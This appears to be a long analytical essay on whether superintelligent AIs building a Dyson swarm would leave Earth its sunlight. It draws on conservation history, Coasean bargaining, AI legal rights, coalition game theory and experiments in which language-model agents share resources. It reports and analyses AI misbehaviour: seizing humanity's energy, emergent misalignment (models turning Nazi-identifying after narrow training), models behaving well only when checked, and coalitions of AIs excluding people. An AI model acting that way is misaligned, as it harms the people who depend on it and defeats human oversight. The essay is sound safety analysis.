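Both sides appeal to how people treat animals and wild places. Christiano's claim that humans exceed one part in a million is easy to support. The United States National Park Service alone has had an annual budget of about $3 billion in recent years, or more than 20 millionths of world income. Governments also give up the timber, minerals and building land inside parks. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that Earth probably makes up no larger a share of the Solar System's planetary mass than national parks do of Earth's land.

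A sceptic in the same discussion replied that people mostly protect land of little value, and do it for their own enjoyment. This is partly true, since mountains and deserts are easier to set aside than good farmland. But the Earth would also be of little value to an AI that controlled a galaxy, so the comparison would still suggest that an AI might spare people once it had expanded.

Yellowstone is a less encouraging example. The US government created the park in 1872 and removed the Native Americans who lived there. Visitors liked elk and deer, so the park's managers had killed off the wolves by 1926, and the government didn't bring wolves back until 1995. An AI that preserved the Earth in this way might remove its people while keeping its forests, much as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

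Timing mattered too. Tens of millions of bison lived in North America in 1800, when settlers still wanted most of the land. By the end of the 1880s, fewer than a thousand were left. Most of the effort to protect them came after hunters had killed them for their hides and ranchers had taken over their grazing land. Protecting bison required little sacrifice by then, but it was almost too late. People would face the same danger from an AI whose concern for them was too weak to protect them until after it had expanded.

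Some species have disappeared even though rescuing them would have cost very little. Biologists warned that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat, was dying out and asked the Australian government to let them breed it in captivity. By the time they went to catch the last bats in August 2009, they could find only one, and it escaped. Nobody wanted the species to die, and Australians would surely have paid for the rescue if they had thought about it, but it was a low priority, and officials acted too late.

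A superintelligence would be much less likely to forget a small task or misjudge how long it had, so the bat is better evidence of how institutions fail than of how an AI would. Farming is more troubling because people kill the animals deliberately, and their concern for them, though real, is too weak to stop it. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, although most would say they care about animals. Christiano is right that people kill cows because they gain something from it, not for arbitrarily small reasons, but the gain is often only a cheaper or tastier meal.

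The precedents support Christiano's claim that minds can care a little about weaker creatures, and that this can be enough when restraint requires almost no sacrifice. They give much less reason to expect that this concern will develop early, or that it will preserve what the weaker creatures themselves value.

### What do today's models tell us?

The best evidence would come from experiments in which a model must choose between finishing its task and protecting a bystander. Research on how good and bad behaviour spread from one setting to another is relevant but less direct.

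Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment* in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that language models trained to write flawed code also behaved badly in quite different ways, such as declaring themselves Nazis. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a small piece of good news. If training a model in one bad behavior leads to others, training it in one good behavior might do the same, and a model trained to be considerate in ordinary conversations might also be considerate to people affected by its work. But they think the result is better evidence about weak AIs than about dangerous ones.

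The result is also a reason to worry that good behaviour is unstable. Qureshi describes it along with related experiments by the researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues. When OpenAI repeated the work on flawed code, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". In another experiment, Evans's team added 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, to the training data, and the model began to identify as him. If so little data can change a model's whole character, its present kindness may not last through years of further training.

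Even a direct test of a model's concern for humans would not show whether that concern would last if the model became far more powerful. Suppose a model gave up 1% of its score on a task to protect a stranger. If this reflected a lasting preference, it would be ten million times stronger than a concern of one part in a billion. Today's models could therefore easily be kind enough to spare the Earth, if they remained as kind. A model that refused to give up 1% might still have a concern of one part in a billion, but a test could detect it only if the sacrifice were extremely small.

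A model in a test also doesn't have to give up galaxies to protect humans, and it may behave well only because it expects someone to check. Future training may change its behaviour too, because developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, and a model that stops to protect someone may score lower. Christiano expects an AI to stop being kind under this sort of pressure.

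## Could people buy their sunlight back, and would owning it help?

An AI that cared too little about people to give them sunlight might still sell it to them, just as strangers trade every day without caring about each other. But people would need to have something the AI wants, and what they have depends partly on whether the law treats the sunlight as theirs to begin with.

### Bargaining over a harm

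The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harms between neighbours are reciprocal. A rancher's stray cattle harm a farmer by eating the crops, but a rule that protects the farmer harms the rancher.

In Coase's example, the crop sells for $1 a ton, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys three more tons a year. Suppose the third steer would earn the rancher $2 before any payment for damage. If the rancher is liable, adding the steer would mean paying another $3 in damages, so the rancher doesn't add it. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will pay up to $3 to keep the steer out, and the rancher would rather accept $2.50 than earn $2. The herd stays at two either way. If the steer earned $4, the rancher would add it under either rule, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

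Economists call the general version the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, states it in two parts. First, if everyone is rational and bargaining costs nothing, people will use resources efficiently, meaning that no further deal could help one person without hurting another, whoever starts with the rights. Second, the resources will also go to the same uses whoever starts with the rights. This second part requires extra conditions, including that a lack of wealth doesn't limit what people can offer for things they value.

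People who need sunlight to live would not meet that condition. Let V be what Earth's sunlight is worth to an AI, W the most people could pay for it, and L the least they would accept to give it up. If the AI holds the right, people keep their light only if W is greater than V, but if people hold the right, they keep it as long as L is greater than V.

For small harms, who holds the right to the light rarely changes the outcome. If a taller building earns a company an extra $50,000 a year and the wheat it shades earns a farmer $20,000, the building will probably go up whoever holds the right. But hardly anyone would sell the light they need to stay alive, so the least people would accept for it (L) has no upper limit, while the most they could pay for it (W) is limited to what they own. If the light is worth more to the AI than people could pay (V > W), the Earth goes dark if the AI holds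 the right, but not if people do.

Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense, because no bargain could restore sunlight to the dark Earth without leaving the AI worse off. In a milder example from Coase, a field earns its farmer $2 a year, but a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage to it. The farmer would give up the field whether or not the rancher was liable for the damage, but only a liable rancher would pay him to do so, at a price between $2 and $3. The farmer can look for other work, but people on a darkened Earth would have nowhere else to go.

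Coase himself thought costless bargaining very unrealistic, so none of this refutes him. According to Medema, he used the assumption as a convenient fiction and mainly wanted economists to compare real institutions, all of which are costly. It is a mistake to infer from the theorem that people would be safe whoever held the right.

### What could people afford?

The Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ kilowatt-hours a year. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, close to the lowest price solar developers have ever offered for electricity, a year's supply would cost about $15 quadrillion. That is more than 100 times annual world output, which is around $120 trillion.

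That price is for electricity, but the AI would be giving up raw light. If it could turn only a third of the light into useful power, the bill would fall to $5 quadrillion, still about 40 times world output. People could also buy much less light and grow crops under lamps. The table uses the earlier estimate that crops for eight billion people need 80,000 gigawatts of light, and leaves out the energy lost in the lamps.

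| Price per kilowatt-hour | All of Earth's sunlight, per year | Light for crops only, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $15 quadrillion (over 100 times world output) | $7 trillion (6% of world output) |
| 0.1 cents | $1.5 quadrillion (13 times) | $700 billion (0.6%) |
| 0.008 cents | $120 trillion (all of it) | $56 billion (0.05%) |
| 0.0008 cents | $12 trillion (a tenth) | $5.6 billion (0.005%) |

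At one cent, humanity as a whole could afford the sunlight its crops need, but not the rest of its daylight. The crop light alone would cost nearly $900 per person, which is more than hundreds of millions of people have to live on in a year.

In an economy that could build a Dyson swarm, energy would probably cost far less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 kilowatts. If it turned a third of that into power for ten years, and cost $20 to build and run, each kilowatt-hour would cost about 0.008 cents. A square metre of ordinary solar panel already costs about $20 at the factory, although putting it in orbit around the Sun would cost far more today.

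Cheaper energy would not help people if their incomes fell as fast as its price, which could happen if AIs did the same work for less. Whether people could buy their sunlight would depend on their share of the whole economy. Even if energy were the only thing an AI economy sold, the Earth's sunlight would cost only one dollar in every 2.2 billion that economy earned. People who kept a billionth of the economy, perhaps as shares in AI companies, could buy all their sunlight and have more than half their income left. But their share would itself be a property right, so this would work only if the AIs honoured it.

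The price of Earth's sunlight would also rise as the swarm grew. While most of the Sun's light still went to waste, a builder could spare the Earth by placing its collectors elsewhere. The light reaching Earth would become valuable to the builder once the swarm was nearly complete and no other sites were left. People would therefore get the best terms by agreeing on a permanent supply early.

### Does trade beat taking?

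People would have to earn the money by selling something to AIs. A common reason for optimism is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
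|---|---|---|
| Work to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Work to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 2.25 buns for every extra hotdog, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. If they trade at two buns per hotdog, both countries save work.

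This arithmetic compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If using the land would save Freedonia three hours and seizing it took one, conquest would save two. Europeans in America could trade with the people who lived there, but often expected to gain more by taking their land. Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's law assumes both parties' labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

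It would be hard for people to buy their sunlight back through trade because each person's share is so large. Divided among eight billion people, the Earth's sunlight comes to about 21 megawatts each. An AI that turned a third of that into electricity could run several thousand of today's AI chips. For the AI to gain more from trading than from keeping the light, the average person would have to do something for it that those chips could not, and that it could not get for less sunlight elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares the plan to selling a billionaire an Oreo cookie for $77, which fails if he can buy one for less in a shop.

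Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about trade in general. They argue that human labour could stay valuable even to an AI that was better at every task, as long as the AI was short of something people don't need. An AI short of chips, for example, might pay people in energy to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for work it valued more.

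An AI short of energy would have no such reason. It could do the work with less energy than a human worker needs, so it would gain by seizing the world's power supply and letting people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might instead invent fusion reactors to end the shortage. That is plausible early on, but an AI completing a Dyson swarm would presumably want more energy than its reactors could supply. Trade therefore protects people best while AIs have little use for their sunlight.

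### Would an AI rather settle than fight?

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument reply that rational rivals usually do better by making a deal than by fighting, because wars destroy resources and the attacker might lose. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would be better off with any split that gave each of them more than 40%.

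By the same arithmetic, people can get a good deal even when they are much weaker. An AI with a 99.9% chance of winning a war that destroyed 0.1% of the resources would expect to end up with 99.8%, so it could offer people nearly 0.2% and still have more than it would expect from fighting. If the resources were the Sun's whole output, 0.2% would be more than four million times the Earth's share. An AI would gain by leaving the Earth its light whenever it expected to lose more than half a billionth of the total by fighting.

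This is a good argument against assuming that an AI would start a war over sunlight, but an AI could build a swarm without one. It could keep adding collectors and leave people to decide whether to attack machines tens of millions of kilometres away. The risk of losses in a conflict would restrain it only if people could inflict them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt AIs much more than people. It might deter an AI that relied on factories on Earth, but not one that had moved its factories into space.

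A settlement might not last, either, because the AI would keep growing stronger. Once it could fight with very little risk, it might no longer accept terms it had agreed to when fighting was risky. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare the problem to the "Thucydides Trap", in which an established power attacks a rising one while it can still win.

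The terms might also be poor. Even the best negotiators could not get people more than the AI would lose by refusing them, and the AI might offer lamps and shelters instead of daylight.

### Property rules and liability rules

Holding title to the sunlight would change people's starting position. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that without entitlements "might makes right", and that a state which assigns an entitlement must also decide how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder cannot sell it.

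Calabresi and Melamed apply the first two kinds of protection to pollution and get four possible rules. Their scheme fits sunlight equally well:

| Who has the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| People, to receive the light | The builder may dim the Earth only if people agree to its offer | The builder may dim the Earth if it pays damages set by a court |
| The builder, to collect the light | People must buy the light at the builder's price | People may stop the builder if they pay it compensation set by a court |

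An entitlement to sunlight is a form of wealth. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, an equal share of the Earth's sunlight would be worth about $1.9 million a year to each person. Owning that share would make people rich even if they could never have afforded to buy it, and they could refuse to sell.

A property rule gives the most protection, but it can block harmless projects. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town's residents and the land only $8 million to its owners, but the deal may fail because some owners hold out for a larger share of the gain. If eight billion people owned the sunlight, any one of them could veto a swarm that dimmed the Sun by a millionth. If people instead had to buy the light, many would keep their money and hope that others paid.

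A liability rule avoids both problems but could be disastrous if the court set the wrong price. Farming, forestry and fishing make up about 4% of world output, or some $5 trillion a year. A court that valued sunlight by the crops it grows might award that sum, which a builder gaining $15 quadrillion would readily pay. It would not cover the $7 trillion for crop lighting. Crops are cheap because they are plentiful, so their present price is a poor measure of what people would lose without them.

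The fourth rule, which lets people stop the builder by compensating it, could work while the swarm was small, because the builder would lose little more than the expense of moving some collectors. Once the swarm was nearly complete, people could not afford the compensation, just as they could not afford to buy the light.

Making sunlight inalienable would prevent people from selling light that others need. Calabresi and Melamed mention future generations as a reason to restrict sales of the right to clean air, since they cannot take part in the bargain. A sensible law might therefore make enough sunlight for crops and a stable climate inalienable, and let builders pay for dimming that leaves that amount intact.

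### Holding the sky in trust

Someone would have to negotiate for all the owners. In his book *Who Owns the Sky?* (2001), the American entrepreneur Peter Barnes proposed a "sky trust" to fill this role for the atmosphere. The trust would limit carbon emissions, sell permits to fossil fuel companies, and pay the proceeds to citizens as equal dividends. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a dividend since 1982.

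A sunlight trust could similarly charge builders for collecting light that would otherwise miss the Earth, and refuse to sell the light that people need. A single trustee would prevent holdouts, and equal dividends would give the poorest people some income from the AI economy. The limit on dimming would matter more than the price, because a trustee tempted by high bids could sell too much.

Creating such a trust would probably require a new treaty, since no state can claim the space around the Sun and so none could hand it to a trustee. Governments would also have to agree on who appoints the trustee.

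### Would legal rights for AIs help?

AIs might respect people's property rights if they relied on the same legal system to protect their own. Under present law, AIs are property, and their owners can switch them off or retrain them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this gives a capable misaligned AI a strong reason to attack people first, and people a strong reason to attack it. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the herders on the shared meadow.

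A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and trade another the next week. In their model, each trade adds 3 to each side's payoff, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

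This model depends on the AI being patient. Salib and Goldstein say that an impatient player would generally need more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. If the trades happened daily, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year before attacking became the better choice.

The model also assumes that an attack yields a one-time gain. Sunlight, once taken, provides a benefit every year. If that benefit were worth more to the AI each year than trade with people, trade would never be worth more in total, however long it continued.

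Human experience gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But trading countries usually need each other's goods and can often hurt each other in a war, and perhaps neither would be true of people and a superintelligence.

People also have no title to sunlight. An AI could pay for every machine, keep every contract and still put the Earth in shadow, unless the law had first given people an entitlement to the light. Rights for AIs could even help a swarm get built faster, because AIs could save their earnings and invest them in collectors.

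Salib and Goldstein's proposal offers a way to close this gap. Under it, AIs would keep their rights only if they accepted certain duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight. A legislature could add a duty to leave the Earth its sunlight. Salib and Goldstein also propose basing penalties on how much a violation helps an AI towards uncontrollable power, even if the violation has done no harm yet. That would suit a swarm of solar collectors, since the first ones would block almost no light, so ordinary damages would be close to zero.

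An AI might obey such a duty because it wanted the legal order to survive. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it prosecuted. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because money lent to them might never be repaid. AIs that saw another AI take people's sunlight might likewise worry about their own property.

They might also decide that property rights were only for AIs. A legal system can last a long time while excluding the people who were there first. In the nineteenth century, American courts protected settlers' land titles while giving Native Americans much weaker rights. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), for example, the US Supreme Court refused to recognise land purchases that private buyers had made directly from Native nations.

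### Acting while AIs still need the law

People's ownership of sunlight would restrain an AI only if the AI respected it or someone could enforce it. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it risked nothing by fighting and gained nothing from trade. They write of that case, "We are dead either way." Their proposal is for AIs that are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need people.

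They recommend granting AIs rights before that stage, and would rather do it too early than too late. In their model, trade is most profitable if both sides expect it to continue, but each will still attack if it expects the other to. People who granted rights to AIs they could easily dominate would make a real sacrifice and show that they meant to cooperate. The danger is that peace would give an AI time and money to grow until it no longer needed anyone.

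The case for creating an entitlement to sunlight early is simpler. No company has a swarm to protect yet, so a ban on dimming the Earth would take nothing from anyone. Governments could make compliance a condition of every licence to launch collectors or mine for their materials while builders still depended on launch sites, factories and customers on Earth. Once a swarm was half built, its owners would have a large investment to defend and might be beyond the reach of any court.

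An early rule protecting the Earth's sunlight might also stay in effect after people lose the power to enforce it. If a builder designed its swarm from the start to let that light through, closing the gap later would add less than a billionth to its energy supply. That gain might not be worth breaking the rule if the builder relied even slightly on contracts with other AIs.

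## If many AIs share the Sun, who pays for restraint?

Thousands of AIs with different owners and aims could share the Solar System without any one of them controlling it all, and some might care about people. How much that would help depends on the kind of harm. Heat and pollution add up, so each AI causes only a small part of the damage and has little reason to stop. Access to sunlight is more fragile, because a single operator can block it even if all the others are careful.

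### A thousand small contributions

Suppose 1,000 equal AIs run industry on Earth, and their machines release heat equal to 10% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Each AI would be using about 60% as much power as humanity does today, and the ground would warm by about 7 K. If one AI shut down all its machines, it would lose all their output, but the ground would cool by only 0.007 K.

Let each AI gain 1 unit from running its machines, and let its heat do 10 units of damage. The outcome depends on who suffers the damage:

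| Who suffers | Each AI, if all run | Each AI, if all stop | People, if all run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs, equally | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| People | +1 | 0 | −10,000 |

In the first case, an AI that runs its machines gains 1 and loses only 0.01, because it bears just 0.1% of the damage they do. All the AIs therefore keep their machines running, and each ends up at −9. Like Hardin's herders, they have a good reason to agree on a limit. In the second case they don't, because every AI is better off and only people lose.

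A little concern for people can be enough to make the AIs stop, but mainly if they act together. Suppose each AI gives people's losses a weight of w relative to its own. An AI that stops alone gives up 1 unit and prevents 10 units of damage, so it stops only if w is above 0.1. If all 1,000 can agree to stop, each still gives up 1 unit, but together they prevent 10,000 units of damage, so a weight above 0.0001 is enough, which is 1,000 times lower.

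The agreement would be hard to keep. An AI with a weight of 0.001 would want the agreement, but it would gain even more if the other 999 stopped and it carried on. Barrett (1999), writing about treaties between states, points out that the best outcome in this kind of game may not last when no central authority can enforce it.

### One gap, many operators

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods by how people's contributions combine. Often the contributions add up. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. The classic example is a dyke around an island, which keeps out the sea only as well as its lowest stretch.

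The Earth's sunlight is only partly a weakest-link good. If a careless operator owned 1% of a swarm's collectors and spread them evenly around the Sun, the Earth would lose about 1% of its light, an additive harm like the heat. But once the rest of the swarm is finished, the only unused light is what the other operators have left for Earth. A screen about 26,500 kilometres wide, 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth, would hide the Sun from everyone on the planet. Its area would be less than a hundred-millionth of that of a complete swarm at 0.5 AU, so even a very small operator could undo everyone else's restraint.

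The limit on the swarm's heat is almost as tight. Holding the warming to 1 K requires keeping about 99% of a complete swarm's infrared away from Earth. An operator that ran 1% of the swarm and radiated its heat in all directions would use up the whole allowance.

*Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) analyses when agreements are stable for public goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution. Contributing more than the lowest contributor achieves nothing. If all the parties are alike, they don't need an agreement, because they all want the same level and nobody can enjoy the benefit while doing less. If they differ, the party that wants the lowest level sets it for everyone, and an agreement fails unless the others pay that party to do more. With payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable.

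An indifferent AI is the extreme case of a least interested party, since it would contribute nothing without payment. Uncertainty about how much restraint is needed would make the problem worse. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran a laboratory experiment in which people contributed towards a target without knowing exactly how high it was. The uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, where others could not make up for one person's low contribution. Builders who disagreed about how much dimming the Earth could stand would have a similar problem.

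### What it would cost to pay the others

Suppose one AI cares about the Earth and controls 1% of all resources, while the others are indifferent but keep their agreements. Leaving the Earth its light costs the whole group 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If the caring AI bears all of that, it gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.01, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of its own wealth. The bill rises as the AI's share of resources falls:

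| Share of all resources the caring AI controls | Share of its own wealth it gives up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One millionth | 0.045% |
| One billionth | 45% |

There is some hope in this calculation because it doesn't require most AIs to care about people. A single AI could cover the whole cost of restraint if it were rich or generous enough. One that set aside only a billionth of its wealth for people would have to control 45% of all wealth to cover the cost alone. If every AI set aside a billionth, together they could cover it twice over.

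The estimated loss also depends on the operators coordinating well enough to catch the light that passes through the gap and misses the Earth. If they don't, they lose about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's output through the gap, and an AI with 1% of all resources would give up 0.05% of its wealth. If the operators could manage only a permanently clear band around the Sun, that AI would give up about half of its wealth.

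The AIs might keep such a bargain because sunlight arrives continuously, so the buyer could pay year by year and stop paying any seller that blocked the light. A seller would then gain nothing by breaking the deal, as long as the payments covered what it lost by letting the light through.

Holdouts are a more serious problem. Any of the other 999 AIs could block the light, so each has a veto. If each demanded a millionth of all resources, the total would be about 0.1% of everything, which is a tenth of the buyer's wealth and more than two million times what the gap costs. An AI with no use for the Earth's light could also threaten to take it just to collect a payment, and the threat would work better the more visibly the buyer cared about people.

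The buyer's one good option is to use mirrors to send the Earth its usual sunlight from the buyer's own 1% of the Sun's output, which would take the same 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of that share. The sunlight would then be closer to what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot good, where the largest single contribution decides how much everyone gets. The buyer would no longer need a gap in anyone else's collectors, but it would still need the others not to block its mirrors or overheat the planet.

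Current AI agents are not especially good at such bargains, although some economists expect agents to make bargaining so easy that parties would reach every deal that could benefit them both. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests agents that negotiate their own contracts and reports that they perform poorly in asymmetric settings. A deal between one AI that cares about the Earth and 999 that don't would be very asymmetric. A superintelligence would presumably negotiate much better than today's models.

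### When would a coalition leave people out?

AIs that shared the Sun would probably agree on some rules, if only to stop their solar collectors from colliding. Whether those rules also protected people would depend on what the AIs stood to lose.

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, model a similar choice between countries, some of which pollution harms and some of which it doesn't. The members of an agreement choose their emissions to maximise their joint payoff. Each member therefore cuts its emissions, compared with what it would emit if pollution did no damage, by

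ℓ × β × E

where E is total pollution, β measures how badly pollution hurts a vulnerable country, and ℓ is the number of vulnerable countries in the agreement. If ℓ is zero, the members cut nothing, however much damage they do to others.

In their numerical example, pollution harms three of the four countries. With no agreement, total emissions are 15.7. They would fall to 11.3 if all four signed, but the fourth country would then earn 3.1 instead of 4.5, so it never joins an existing agreement. Only agreements between two of the harmed countries are stable, and these reduce emissions only to 14.4.

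A penalty for leaving can change this. If the penalty is at least 1.42, nearly a third of what the fourth country earns alone, an agreement between all four countries is stable. But the penalty doesn't bring in countries that never joined, and the agreement still forms only if the fourth country happens to sign first, which has a probability of about 19% in the model.

Most AIs would be in the fourth country's position. People would be vulnerable, but they would have few emissions to cut in return and might not be members at all. People's protection would depend on how many members had a stake in their welfare, either because they cared about people or because they had customers and factories on Earth. It would also depend on whether those members controlled something the others needed, such as chips or access to crowded orbits, and could withhold it from anyone who refused to sign.

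Members might also worry about setting a precedent for taking from the weak, but a rule that protected only AIs would address that worry with less restraint.

If 1,000 AIs agreed to exclude people and split the Earth's sunlight among themselves, each would get 1.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, more than eight times the power humanity uses today, and would face little risk of retaliation.

Cooperation among AIs could therefore make people worse off. The AIs could solve their own tragedy of the commons and most people would still die. Traffic rules that prevented collisions would help the AIs finish the swarm, and a heat limit that suited machines might still be far too high for people.

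### What the ozone treaty had

The ozone layer is one clear case of an unowned commons that almost every party with a stake in it paid to protect. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and every country has since ratified it. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state if current policies continue.

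The treaty succeeded partly because the countries that had to act were protecting themselves. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, ozone loss increases the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. The US government estimated that the treaty would save the country trillions of dollars, mostly by preventing cancer deaths, and cost it tens of billions.

Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty changed their incentives. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out. Richer countries pay into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs. An Executive Committee manages the fund, and United Nations agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects (WMO, *Expanding the Watch*). The payments are much like those Caparrós and Finus recommend.

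| What helped protect the ozone layer | Would AIs sharing the Sun have it? |
|---|---|
| Ozone loss harmed the countries that had to act | Mostly not, since machines don't need daylight or cool air |
| Industry developed affordable substitutes | Yes, since AIs can collect nearly all their light elsewhere |
| Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out | Only if AIs need to trade with one another |
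| Richer members paid poorer ones to comply | Only if a wealthy AI cares about people |
| Scientists could detect violations | Yes, since astronomers can see which collectors cast a shadow |
| The damage built up over decades | Probably not, if industry doubles every few weeks or months |
| The people at risk had governments to negotiate for them | Only if the AIs let people take part |

The ozone layer was also easier to protect because damage to it was additive, with each emitter contributing only a part. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A comparable lapse by one operator near the Earth could block the Earth's sunlight completely.

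More encouragingly, the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. WMO says 164 parties have ratified it and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. Once an agreement has members, money and inspectors, it can take on a harm its founders did not have in mind. AIs that started with traffic rules might likewise add protection for the Earth later, if some of them pressed for it.

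### Experiments on AI agents that share a resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, were the first to test whether groups of language models can look after a commons. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches and then discuss them, and the remaining fish double. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute.

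Most of the 15 models tested ruined the resource in every run, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53% of runs. That fell to 33% when a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established agents. Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could communicate.

Newer models do better among equals, but unequal power can undo this. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model draw from a shared pool of money for up to 12 rounds. In one version, a king moved last and could take everything left. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run among equals and in none with a king. GPT-4o preserved it in every run of both versions. Across all 11 models, the survival rate was 73% lower with a king, and 87% lower if the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

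GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable shares correctly, yet its pools collapsed within a round or two under a king, so the failures had little to do with arithmetic. More reasoning does not reliably help either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often free-ride in games where players can contribute to a common fund.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 on a shared energy reserve. Four copies of each model had to keep their own power on and could not communicate. They preserved the reserve when demand was at or below the most it could replenish. When demand was 20% above that level, they drew the reserve down so far that they reduced their own future supply. Even selfish agents would have preserved it if they were patient enough, so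 the models behaved like impatient agents.

In the most relevant test, agents could vote on whom to exclude. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave five agents a fishery and let them write their own laws as short computer programs. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The results for all eight appear below with those of the earlier studies.

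| Study | Setting | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, GPT-4o | Five equals | 53% |
| | Four equals and a selfish newcomer | 33% |
| Borah, GPT-5 | Four equals | 100% |
| | Three subordinates and a king | 0% |
| Rehm, eight models | Plenty of fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| | Plenty of fish, agents make laws | 75% |
| | Too few fish for all, no laws | 0% |
| | Too few fish for all, agents make laws | 2.5% |

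Success in the first two studies means that the resource lasted 12 rounds. In Rehm's, it also means that nobody starved, but a run can still count as a success if the group expelled someone. The gain from lawmaking when fish were plentiful is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

When there were too few fish, the agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. In a controlled replay, the same law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. This is worrying for people, because a rule that allowed more heat or more collectors would not name anyone either.

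A reserve of money had a better effect. When the agents started with a shared treasury, they succeeded in 27.5% of runs with too few fish, and in 10 of those 11 successful runs they kept all five members. Letting them reason for longer raised the success rate just as much, but they expelled someone in every successful run. The agents were much less inclined to expel anyone when they could easily afford not to, which gives some support to the hope that wealthy AIs would spare people.

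None of these shared-resource experiments includes harm to outsiders. In GovSim's river scenario, dirty water hurts only the factory owners, although a downstream village would be easy to add. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues deliberately kept the consequences within the group that caused them. The results show how well agents protect a resource they need themselves, but an AI would not need the Earth's daylight.

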